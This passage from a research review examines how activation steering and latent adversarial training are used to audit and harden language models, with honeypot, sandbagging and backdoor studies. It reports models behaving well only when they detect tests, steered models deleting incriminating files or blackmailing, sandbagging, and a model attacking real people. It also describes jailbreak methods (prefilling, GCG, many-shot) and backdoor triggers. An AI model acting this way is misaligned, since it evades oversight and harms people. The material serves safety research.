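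Donnelly and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign § in its answer whenever it recognizes a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They steered it at six layers with a vector based on the work of Hua and colleagues. At each layer, the vector was 10 percent as long as the activation when they steered toward "test" and 12 percent as long when they steered toward "deployment". They compared steering with a system prompt line that told the model whether it was being tested. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the sign.

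| Source of the prompts | No change | Steered toward "test" | Told it is a test | Steered toward "deployment" | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 40.8 | 94.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| WildChat (ordinary conversations) | 14.8 | 37.5 | 62.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

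Steering toward "deployment" worked on the harmful requests, where the model rarely printed the sign anyway. It mostly failed on exam questions, which the model almost always recognized as a test. Telling the model that it wasn't in a test worked everywhere. But this model had learned a simple rule about tests. A model that doubted such statements might not respond to them, and steering would then be worth trying.

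The ordinary conversations show how steering can produce a false alarm. Steering toward "test" raised the rate of the sign from 14.8 to 37.5 percent, although the conversations themselves hadn't changed. A tester who took the sign as evidence of what the model had recognized in the text would be wrong about many of them, because the vector had supplied the idea of a test. The system prompt had the same effect, and a stronger one. (Some of the conversations do look like tests, which may explain part of the 14.8 percent.)

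### Matched pairs

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models with a planted behavior from Qwen3-8B, and a control for each. One of them fails to warn users of clear dangers, but only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review its answers, while its control always warns them.

They ran ten prompt attacks on all ten models, 100 times each. Five attacks supplied the start of the model's answer, and five instructed the model to speak as another character. Each attack produced the behavior at indistinguishable rates in the planted models and the controls. In Kaur's terms, such a success doesn't change the odds that a model has the hidden behavior. Prompt attacks can therefore cause false alarms too, at least when they are strong enough to create the behavior.

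Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the behavior, without the system prompt that normally triggers it, and updated only a small random share of the weights. If a model already has the behavior, a small change should make it show the behavior everywhere. With 5 percent of the weights updated, every planted model showed more of the behavior than its control. The test could not tell the two apart when the share was too small for either to learn anything or so large that both learned the behavior.

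A real tester may not have a control, so they also compared each planted model's response to training on all five behaviors. For this they used a ratio:

recovered share = behavior after training a fraction of the weights / behavior after training all of them.

Four of the five models recovered nearly all of their own behavior with 5 percent of the weights, but not the other behaviors. The test missed the fifth, which had learned to leave tasks unfinished. Kane and colleagues report differences between models and behaviors but give no fixed rule for flagging a model, so their results don't provide a false alarm rate that a tester could use elsewhere. The useful share of the weights also varied. It was 3 to 10 percent for most behaviors but 10 to 50 percent for unfinished tasks.

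This test changes weights, as the fine-tuning attacks of Che and colleagues do. Nobody has run latent attacks on the same pairs of models, which would be well suited to them because the two models in each pair differ only in the hidden behavior.

### Planted behaviors may be too easy to find

Experimenters usually plant a behavior by briefly fine-tuning a finished model. This may leave the model's existing abilities largely unchanged underneath, so that a modest disturbance can undo the planted behavior. A behavior learned over a whole training run may share more of its internal mechanisms with useful abilities, so noise strong enough to break the concealment could also break those abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals, and that models of the second kind might also resist being unlocked.

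How often a test finds a planted behavior depends a lot on how experimenters planted it. In AuditBench, some models learned their behavior from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. With the best tool, the investigating agent found the behavior in more than 80 percent of runs on the models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on the models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when Sheshadri and colleagues had also used the stronger of their two methods to stop the models from confessing.

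Kane and colleagues partly avoided this limit by testing behaviors that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it couldn't have run. Another team needed a large search to find prompts that trigger this, and the same search found none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the trainable weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. The evidence for noise is much weaker outside planted models, because Mistral Large is the only such case in the work of Tice and colleagues, and its sandbagging depended on one phrase in the prompt.

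## Activation-level audits of released models

When a developer releases a large model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model. Since September 2025, several of Anthropic's system cards have included experiments that perturb the model's activations. Nobody planted a hidden behavior in these models, so the testers have no known answer to check their results against. They mainly want to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes that somebody is testing it. If so, training has suppressed the bad behavior during tests without removing it.

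### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The first of these experiments appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main test used 100 honeypots, invented situations in which a model can do something harmful, apparently without being caught. In one, company emails reveal that a compliance scan is about to uncover the model's misconduct, and that a maintenance window will let it delete the incriminating files without leaving a log. The model took no harmful action in any of the situations, but in more than 80 percent of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

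Anthropic picked fourteen directions in the activations that might represent this recognition. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, that people can often interpret. Four of the ten features were more active on tests of misbehavior in the final model than in an early version. They respond to fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. The testers found the other six less systematically, for example by checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test.

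The last four directions came from pairs of prompts. For example, the testers took the activations at the final token of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the final token of "The following is a real scenario".

They then steered the model away from one direction at a time by subtracting a fixed multiple of it from the activation at every token position. Unlike Arditi and colleagues' projection, this can overshoot zero. If an activation extends 2 units along the "test" direction and the testers subtract 5, it ends up at −3, so the subtraction may push the model toward "this is real" as well as removing its signs of a test. The testers used trial and error to find the largest multiple that didn't garble the output, and discarded any transcripts that were still garbled.

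Steering against any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering against some of them also led to harmful actions, as the table shows for the honeypots and two other tests.

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, without steering | Harmful actions, without steering | Harmful actions, most effective direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
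| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the directions gave rates of harmful action between 0 and 5 percent on the honeypots. A single harmful action in 100 could easily be noise, and 8 or 9 percent is the highest of fourteen results, so it probably overstates that direction's effect somewhat. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features of the same length as the chosen features. The random features reduced mentions of a test by less and led to no harmful actions. If each was run on all 100 honeypots, there were 1,000 attempts without a harmful action, so chance is a poor explanation for the 8 or 9 percent.

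However, the random features don't control for the length of the four directions from prompt pairs, because Anthropic gave all the features the same length but let those four directions vary.

Even under steering, the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions in about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the research sabotage scenarios. An earlier version was more sensitive to steering, which sometimes pushed its rate of harmful actions on the honeypots above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that only part of the improvement during training came from the model recognizing tests.

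Anthropic also steered the model during 50 automated audits, in which another language model invents a situation and plays the other parts over several turns. Steering against the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of bad behavior, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those from steering with random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own.

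### Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

For its next large model, Anthropic stopped training on situations that resembled honeypots, hoping the model would rely less on recognizing tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that an early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at a similar level. Anthropic suspects that it had taught the model to think about the motives behind a prompt, and that testing is often a plausible one.

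The testers took all their steering vectors from the model's middle layer and scaled them to be a quarter as long as the average activation there. Two of the vectors came from contrasting prompts in Hua and colleagues' work on a model with a planted behavior. In the automated audits, steering the model away from recognizing tests modestly increased bad behavior. Steering with random features had a similar but weaker effect, so Anthropic infers that some of the increase came from disturbing the model at all.

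In a blackmail scenario, some of the chosen vectors slightly increased harmful actions, while random vectors did not. In two other scenarios of this kind, nothing changed. On tests of deceiving users and of flattery, some of the chosen vectors made the model behave worse and others made it behave better, and random vectors sometimes had effects just as large. The testers also couldn't use a drop in mentions of being tested to confirm that the steering had worked on these two tests, because the model had rarely mentioned it even before steering.

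One experiment came close to a test of removal. In a preliminary check for sandbagging, Anthropic asked the model questions about laboratory protocols and cloning while steering against test recognition and, separately, against refusal. The scores didn't change significantly. That is some evidence that the model wasn't hiding an ability, but only if the steering used the right directions. Roger's password-locked math model also failed to improve under random noise, although it certainly had a hidden ability.

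Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, introduced a better control. The experiment used three vectors from contrasting prompts: one for recognizing a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. Unlike random features, the control vectors were made in a similar way, from contrasting sentences about neutral subjects, such as a train arriving at a station or leaving it.

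The testers steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Because the residual stream carries each addition forward, the combined effect isn't necessarily weaker than that of steering at one layer with a strength of 0.25.

Steering against test recognition moderately increased bad behavior in the audits, while the control vectors had small or nonsignificant effects. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model rose most. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still behaved better overall than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran this experiment on an early version of the model, and the experiment with Sonnet 4.5 had shown how much early and final versions can differ.

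### Missed tests or damaged judgment

A rise in bad behavior under steering has two possible explanations. The model may have behaved well without steering because it detected the test, in which case it might behave worse in real use. The perturbation may instead have damaged the model's judgment, in which case its behavior under steering is a poor predictor of its behavior on real inputs.

In the compliance scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files without steering and didn't mention a test. When the testers steered it away from "testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the files without writing any reasoning about why. Anthropic notes that this is unusual, because models that misbehave without steering normally discuss what they are about to do. The model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or the steering may have weakened its reasoning.

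Control directions help separate the two explanations, because if any push of that size would damage the model, pushing along a control direction should cause that damage too. On this evidence, general damage doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's behavior in the honeypots, but it probably explains part of the rise in Opus 4.5's audits. The neutral vectors make general damage an unlikely explanation for Mythos Preview's cooperation with misuse.

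Controls like these can't rule out damage specific to one direction. The "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes words such as "fraud", and a model probably needs something like it to detect dishonest instructions. Steering against it could make the model easier to deceive in real situations as well as in tests. Steering against random features wouldn't reveal this damage because they are unrelated to suspicion.

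A vector may also combine recognition of a test with a tendency to behave well. Anthropic considers this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 because the contrasting prompts didn't mention good or bad conduct. This argument is weaker for one of the Mythos Preview vectors, which came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching.

Other results in the system cards bear on the same question:

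- Steering led to no harmful actions in the financial crimes test, where Sonnet 4.5 had seldom mentioned being tested. Broad damage to its judgment should have caused some there too.
- In one audit, the steered Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that this violated the policy. It could still tell that the action was wrong.
- Opus 4.5 kept its biology scores under steering, so vectors of that length left at least its factual knowledge intact.

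Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering, which avoids the damage that steering can cause. It ran each honeypot ten times on an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and excluded the answers that mentioned a test. In the remaining answers, the four features that had grown during training were slightly more active when the model behaved well. The same pattern appeared, but more weakly, when Anthropic measured the features on the prompts alone. Recognizing tests therefore seems to affect the model's behavior even without steering, but these features explain only a small part of the variation.

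The evidence favors the first explanation for Sonnet 4.5's honeypots, though the effect is modest. This doesn't necessarily mean the model was deceiving anyone, because, as Anthropic points out, recognizing a test could simply remind a model of its ethical principles.

A stronger control would be a model that behaves well whether or not it detects a test. If steering made that model misbehave too, steering would clearly be damaging the model. None of the three experiments includes such a control, although Kane and colleagues' matched pairs show how to build one.

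### When the model recognizes the test

These audits matter more as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, but it still limits what good behavior in such a test can prove.

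Suppose a model never misbehaves on prompts it treats as tests and misbehaves on 10 percent of all others. If it treats 96 percent of testers' prompts as tests, testers will see a rate of 0.4 percent, while users whose prompts it doesn't treat as tests will see 10 percent. Trying more prompts of the same kind won't correct this underestimate, and stranger prompts may make it worse because they look more like tests.

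Evaluators ran into this problem before Mythos 5.2. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group, couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5's deception rates were low partly because the model recognized it was being tested. In another case, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

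Models can also recognize a test without saying so in their output. Anthropic looks for this with a method introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model translates an activation into a sentence, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that sentence. In the audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed signs of test recognition, most of them only in the translations. In transcripts of real coding work by Anthropic's staff, the share was about 0.3 percent. Real use thus rarely makes the model suspect a test, which is why testers want to see how it behaves without that suspicion. But ordinary coding offers few chances to do serious harm, and the rate might be higher when the stakes are higher.

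For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that internal readings linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behavior. The objection is fair, because readings can show that recognition accompanied a choice, but finding out what the model would have chosen without it requires an intervention. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, Anthropic had described the effects of test recognition on behavior as modest.

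Prompts can also serve as an intervention, and they keep the model in states that real text produces. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs with cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative, but damage from a perturbation can't explain it.

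A model may behave worse when it suspects a test. During a security exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people outside it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. Steering such a model away from the idea that it is being tested might make it behave better. A tester who expects steering to reveal only hidden bad behavior could misread that improvement as a sign of safety.

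Newer models behaved better in these replications. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognized the tests. Steering the newer models' activations in the same situations, with neutral controls, would be one way to find out.

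### How far Anthropic trusts these tools

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. One reason, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less and less of what it computes. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

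Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text on models in use, but it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Its results for Mythos Preview support that caution, because the translations agreed only weakly with a probe for test recognition. Anthropic had built the probe from contrasting prompts, the same kind of material it used to make the steering vectors.

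## Training against latent attacks, and later tests of the trained models

Developers can use latent attacks for training as well as for testing. In latent adversarial training (LAT), an attack perturbs a model's activations while the developer trains the model to behave well despite the perturbations. Jermyn proposed this in 2022 with the Surgeon, and two years later researchers applied it to language models with billions of parameters. Other groups have since attacked the trained models, and their results help show whether LAT removes a behavior or only makes the model resist certain perturbations.

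### One round of training

With the model split, as in a latent attack, into f (up to the attacked layer) and g (the rest), Casper and colleagues write the goal of the training as

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the desired answer, and the sum runs over the training examples. The maximization is the attack, in which projected gradient descent searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss on y while the weights stay fixed. The developer then trains the model by adjusting the weights to minimize the loss with that perturbation in place. The two steps alternate, so each new attack targets the most recently updated model. Ordinary adversarial training works the same way but adds δ to x instead of f(x).

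This attack is untargeted. In the targeted version of Sheshadri and colleagues, each harmful request comes with a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The attack looks for the δ that minimizes

attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)),

and the developer then changes the weights to minimize the mirror image,

defense loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)).

Both losses use the perturbed model's probabilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer is a single token and that the unperturbed model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.05. Without the perturbation, the defense loss would be 0.16 (using natural logarithms), so training on this request would hardly change the model. If the attack shifts the two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the loss rises to 2.53, which gives the developer an error to correct through training.

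A model could satisfy the defense loss by refusing everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues add a second loss on harmless conversations, which they always compute without a perturbation. In their Llama 2 experiments, this loss trains the model to give the helpful answers in the data. In their Llama 3 experiments, it penalizes differences between the model's token probabilities and the original model's. The Llama 3 version generally worked better.

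The developer also has to choose which layers to perturb and the perturbation budget ε. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and settled on early ones for language models, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers instead of one. Both groups chose ε by trying several values.

Their clipping is meant to keep the activations plausible, but it limits each neuron only loosely. As they describe it, the permitted range runs from the lowest to the highest unperturbed value across all neurons in the batch. A neuron that normally stays near zero could therefore reach the same value as the most active neuron, if the perturbation budget allows it.

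### Training against unknown failures

To test LAT against failures that a developer hasn't found, Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model and then trained each model further on clean data, without using the triggers. They compared LAT with adversarial training on the input and with random perturbations of the activations, of the same size as LAT's. The random perturbations show whether any disturbance would do. (For text, the input-level attack perturbed embeddings, because the experimenters wanted to avoid searching over tokens.)

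Any of these methods can make a model more robust while worsening its ordinary performance. The experimenters therefore ran each one with several budgets, saved many checkpoints, and drew a curve through the best combinations of robustness and ordinary performance. They compared the methods by the area under these curves.

LAT's advantage was largest for an image classifier. Against 18 kinds of attack not used in training, its improvement in area was 68 percent greater than that of input-level training. It was also 68 percent greater for backdoors triggered by a small patch pasted into the image, but only 1.5 percent greater for backdoors triggered by something that occurs naturally in photographs. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage was about 1 percent on both human-written adversarial texts and backdoors. LAT also had one more setting to tune than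 input-level training, the choice of layer.

The third model was Llama 2 7B, which the experimenters first trained on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text. They also planted eight backdoors, keywords that each made the model produce a nonsensical string. When they then trained it on desirable text from one public dataset, LAT removed the backdoors better than input-level training did, but it did worse with a different dataset and the same backdoors.

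In some runs, all three methods made the backdoors stronger, including the random perturbations. This depended on the settings and on when training stopped. Casper and colleagues could detect it because they knew the trigger keywords. A developer who doesn't know them can't measure whether LAT has weakened or strengthened the backdoor.

### Aiming at a known behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attack more information by specifying which bad behavior it should produce, and first tested this approach on jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attempts on Llama 3 8B that an automatic grader counted as successful. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and the team combined it with GCG.

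| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training, embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |

The models in the last column were trained with LAT and also against targeted attacks on their input embeddings, a method that Xhonneux and colleagues developed at about the same time. On Llama 2 7B, refusal training with embedding attacks but without LAT cut prefilling success from 0.277 to 0.043 and many-shot success from 0.208 to zero. LAT improved the average further, but embedding attacks may account for much of the difference between the last two columns. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced targeted LAT with untargeted LAT, the model did much worse against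 prefilling and GCG.

On Llama 3 8B, the training lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions only slightly, from 0.638 to 0.613, and the model still complied with 99.8 percent of harmless requests. On Llama 2 7B, R2D2, a defense that runs a GCG search during training, needed about 700 times as many passes through the model as this training did. The attack success rates may be too high for all the models, because the experimenters estimate that in some cases most of the answers the grader counted as harmful weren't. In manual tests, they could also still get instructions for a simple weapon by presenting the question as curiosity from a history class.

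The second test used five models with backdoors that other researchers had planted. Each model normally gave harmless answers but gave harmful ones when the prompt contained a certain keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the models with and without LAT, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They didn't use the trigger keywords, but they used a collection of harmful text as the attack's target. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table covers four of the five backdoors.

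| Trigger | Before, with trigger | Preference training, with trigger | With LAT, with trigger | With LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

LAT greatly weakened the backdoors. Ordinary preference training achieved nothing comparable and made the problem slightly worse for the fifth backdoor. But LAT did not fully remove the backdoors, since the last two columns still differ by 1 to 4 points, which means the keyword still changed the answers.

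Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT method requires a rough idea of what the backdoor does, so they go too far in suggesting that it solves the problem posed by Hubinger's sleeper agents. A developer who suspects a hidden behavior but can't say what it is has no target for the attack and has to use untargeted LAT, which has had mixed results against backdoors.

### Forgetting and relearning

In the third test, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to unlearning. They trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter and scored how much knowledge of the books it still showed, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the score was 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it. When the prompt was a plea for help with a grandmother's favorite stories, the score was 0.066 without LAT and 0.034 with it.

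These gains nearly disappeared in a variant of the experiment with more natural perturbations. The experimenters rescaled the budget to account for activations varying more in some directions than in others. The score with a summary was 0.130 without LAT and 0.119 with it, and the score for the plea was 0.052 without LAT and 0.050 with it. They also trained a small add-on instead of all the weights, so the rescaling may not be the cause. LAT's benefit in the first version may still have come from perturbations unlike anything the model normally computes.

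They also used unlearning to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from another model, Zephyr 7B. To test the removal, they fine-tuned the model up to 20 times on the same two passages of the forgotten material. On average, this closed 74.7 percent of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning hadn't used LAT, and 59.9 percent when it had.

These percentages make the LAT models look more resistant to relearning than they were. In the two cases below, they scored lower after relearning mainly because they started lower. With the RMU method, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose by 6.6 points both without LAT (from 0.284 to 0.350) and with it (from 0.244 to 0.310). But the original model scored 0.432, so the rise closed 45 percent of the gap without LAT and only 35 percent with it. With gradient ascent on biology, the LAT model gained slightly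 more than the other (28.5 points against 25.6), although the other model had by then returned to the original's accuracy and had little room to gain more.

Che and colleagues later included RMU with LAT among their eight unlearning methods for Llama 3 8B. Their best tampering attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology from 0.32 to 0.64 for RMU with LAT, and from 0.26 to 0.57 for RMU alone. The rises were nearly the same, so LAT didn't necessarily make the model easier to attack. But by the measure that Sheshadri and colleagues used, tampering closed 84 percent of the gap for the model with LAT and 70 percent for the one without it, the reverse of the earlier result. LAT didn't help against prompts either. The best prompt attack raised accuracy to 0.39 with LAT and 0.34 without it.

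Each figure comes from a single checkpoint, and the attacks were different from those in the first study, so this isn't an exact replication. Casper and Aidan Ewart worked on both studies, so the result is unlikely to reflect hostility to the method. Two of the nine refusal models that Che and colleagues attacked were also LAT models from Sheshadri and colleagues, and tampering worked on all nine.

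O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, added LAT to circuit breakers on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They perturbed activations at six layers and took four attack steps per training step. The models with and without LAT performed about equally well overall, though LAT tended to help against some prompt attacks.

### What happens to the refusal direction

LAT trains a model to refuse even when its activations are perturbed, so it might also protect against an attack that removes the refusal direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested this on three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one with further training against embedding attacks, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They computed a refusal direction from each model using Arditi and colleagues' method and removed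 it at every layer and position. They also tested removing some of the directions from models other than the ones they were computed from. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model | Its own direction removed | The chat model's direction removed | The LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| With embedding attacks | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
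| With LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues at first called the LAT model the most robust of the three, because it refused most often when the same direction was used to attack all three models. In the paper, they instead stress that it did worst against its own direction, and they describe a trade-off between these two kinds of robustness.

The evidence for the trade-off is weak. The LAT model and the chat model differ by 3.5 points when each is attacked with its own direction, which could easily be chance with 520 requests. The model trained on embedding attacks did clearly better than both. But an attacker with the weights can also use directions from other models. The LAT model's direction worked best on all three models, and the code is public, so anyone can get a similar one by applying LAT to a copy of the model. Against that attack, the LAT model refused more often than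 the chat model, by a margin that chance doesn't readily explain. The first reading is therefore reasonably well supported, but even the LAT model refused only one request in six.

The experiment also shows why the LAT model's direction is so effective. Abbas and colleagues paired harmful instructions with harmless ones, took the difference in activations for each pair, and calculated how much of the variation lay along a few directions. Two directions accounted for about 74 percent of it in the LAT model, 54 percent in the chat model, and 49 percent in the model trained on embedding attacks. LAT had concentrated the information about refusal, so a single direction captures more of it. The experimenters had expected LAT to scatter this information, which would have made it hard to remove. Refusal also stayed in the same part of the network, and layer 14 was still the best place to attack.

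These models had the untargeted training of Casper and colleagues, so the result may not carry over to targeted LAT.

### A forced opening and a steering attack

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, compared two attacks on the standard Llama 3 8B chat model and a version trained with LAT, using 572 harmful requests. One is a simple text attack that forces the model to begin its answer with "Here", which usually leads it to comply with the request. The other steers the model's activations away from the refusal direction.

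| Model | No attack | Forced "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

The model trained with LAT resisted the forced-opening prompt attack every time, while the other model almost never did. LAT had little effect on steering, so a tester who had only the steering results would have rated the two models almost equally unsafe. Mishra and colleagues use this example to argue that success with steering isn't evidence that a user could get the same behavior with text.

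However, it is only one text attack, and this model should find it easy to resist, because training against perturbations that make an affirmative opening likely is close to training against the opening itself. The history-class question had worked on the LAT models of Sheshadri and colleagues. Mishra and colleagues also judged success by searching the answers for certain phrases, so some of the answers counted in the 0.910 may be nonsense that contains no refusal.

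The LAT model may have failed under steering because it was never trained against perturbations to its own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt, whereas Mishra and colleagues add their vector at every position, including those in the answer. A model trained only on prompt perturbations has never had to keep refusing while the activations of its answer are altered. Running LAT with perturbations at the answer positions would test this explanation, but the attack would have to be designed to avoid directly forcing the model to produce the harmful text.

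### Costs on other models

Most of the evidence on LAT comes from Llama models that LAT's developers tuned themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares LAT with the paper's own defense on four models. The tests used twelve jailbreaks, including role-play prompts and requests that a language model had rewritten to be more persuasive. A safety score of 100 would mean that no jailbreak produced anything harmful. Utility is the average of the scores for answering exam questions, following ordinary instructions, and writing fluently.

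| Model | Safety before | Safety with LAT | Utility before | Utility with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 74.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 84.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 83.1 |

Llama's safety score was excellent, but the model was barely usable. Its instruction-following score fell from 84.5 to 17.4 and its fluency score from 99.8 to 31.6. Many jailbreaks are elaborate instructions, so they will fail on a model that can't follow instructions, whether or not it has lost any harmful ability.

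LAT worked better on Qwen, where safety rose by 26 points and utility fell by less than 2. At a setting that limited the loss on each utility measure to 10 points, the defense that Assogba and colleagues propose did worse than LAT on both safety and utility. Their defense adjusts selected sparse autoencoder features while the model runs, and its main advantage is that a developer can change its strength after training.

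The differences between models may come largely from the settings. Assogba and colleagues list the same layers and the same budget of 6.0 for all four models, although a vector of length 6 can perturb one model much more than another. Layer 24, the last one they perturbed, is near the end of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, but a little past the middle of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. Both teams that developed LAT for language models had warned that it needs careful tuning. With good tuning, Sheshadri and colleagues avoided most of the damage to Llama 3, at least on the measures they used.

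Researchers are still looking for versions that require less computation or apply more broadly. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed by generating the attack on a smaller copy of the model that keeps only the most important feed-forward neurons. It covers language models used as classifiers and leaves free-form text generation to future work. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted LAT to statements from a personality questionnaire. The attack pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and the training teaches it to disagree anyway.

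### Resistance without removal

LAT often does what Casper and colleagues intended, since the trained models resisted several kinds of jailbreak that weren't part of their training. It wasn't meant to defend against people who can edit activations, so a LAT model that fails under steering hasn't failed at its intended task.

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesized, more ambitiously, that LAT might remove the circuitry behind a harmful behavior. They wrote in 2024 that their results supported this without confirming it, and the later tests count against it. A LAT model that gives harmful answers as soon as somebody steers it away from refusing must have kept the ability to write them, and if a few examples bring back most of its knowledge of biology, the training did not remove that knowledge.

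The losses used in LAT also give little reason to expect removal. They depend only on how likely the model is to give each answer while the attack perturbs its activations. A model can lower them by losing the ability to write the harmful answer, or by refusing so firmly that perturbations within the budget don't change the outcome. The second probably takes a smaller change to the weights, and the more concentrated internal representation of refusal that Abbas and colleagues found may be a sign of it.

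A LAT model's resistance to the kind of perturbation it was trained on is therefore weak evidence that the behavior was removed. Training can teach a model to withstand a particular attack, just as it can teach it to refuse particular prompts. A test needs an attack that the training didn't use, such as steering at other positions or fine-tuning, and a control to check that the attack itself isn't adding the behavior.

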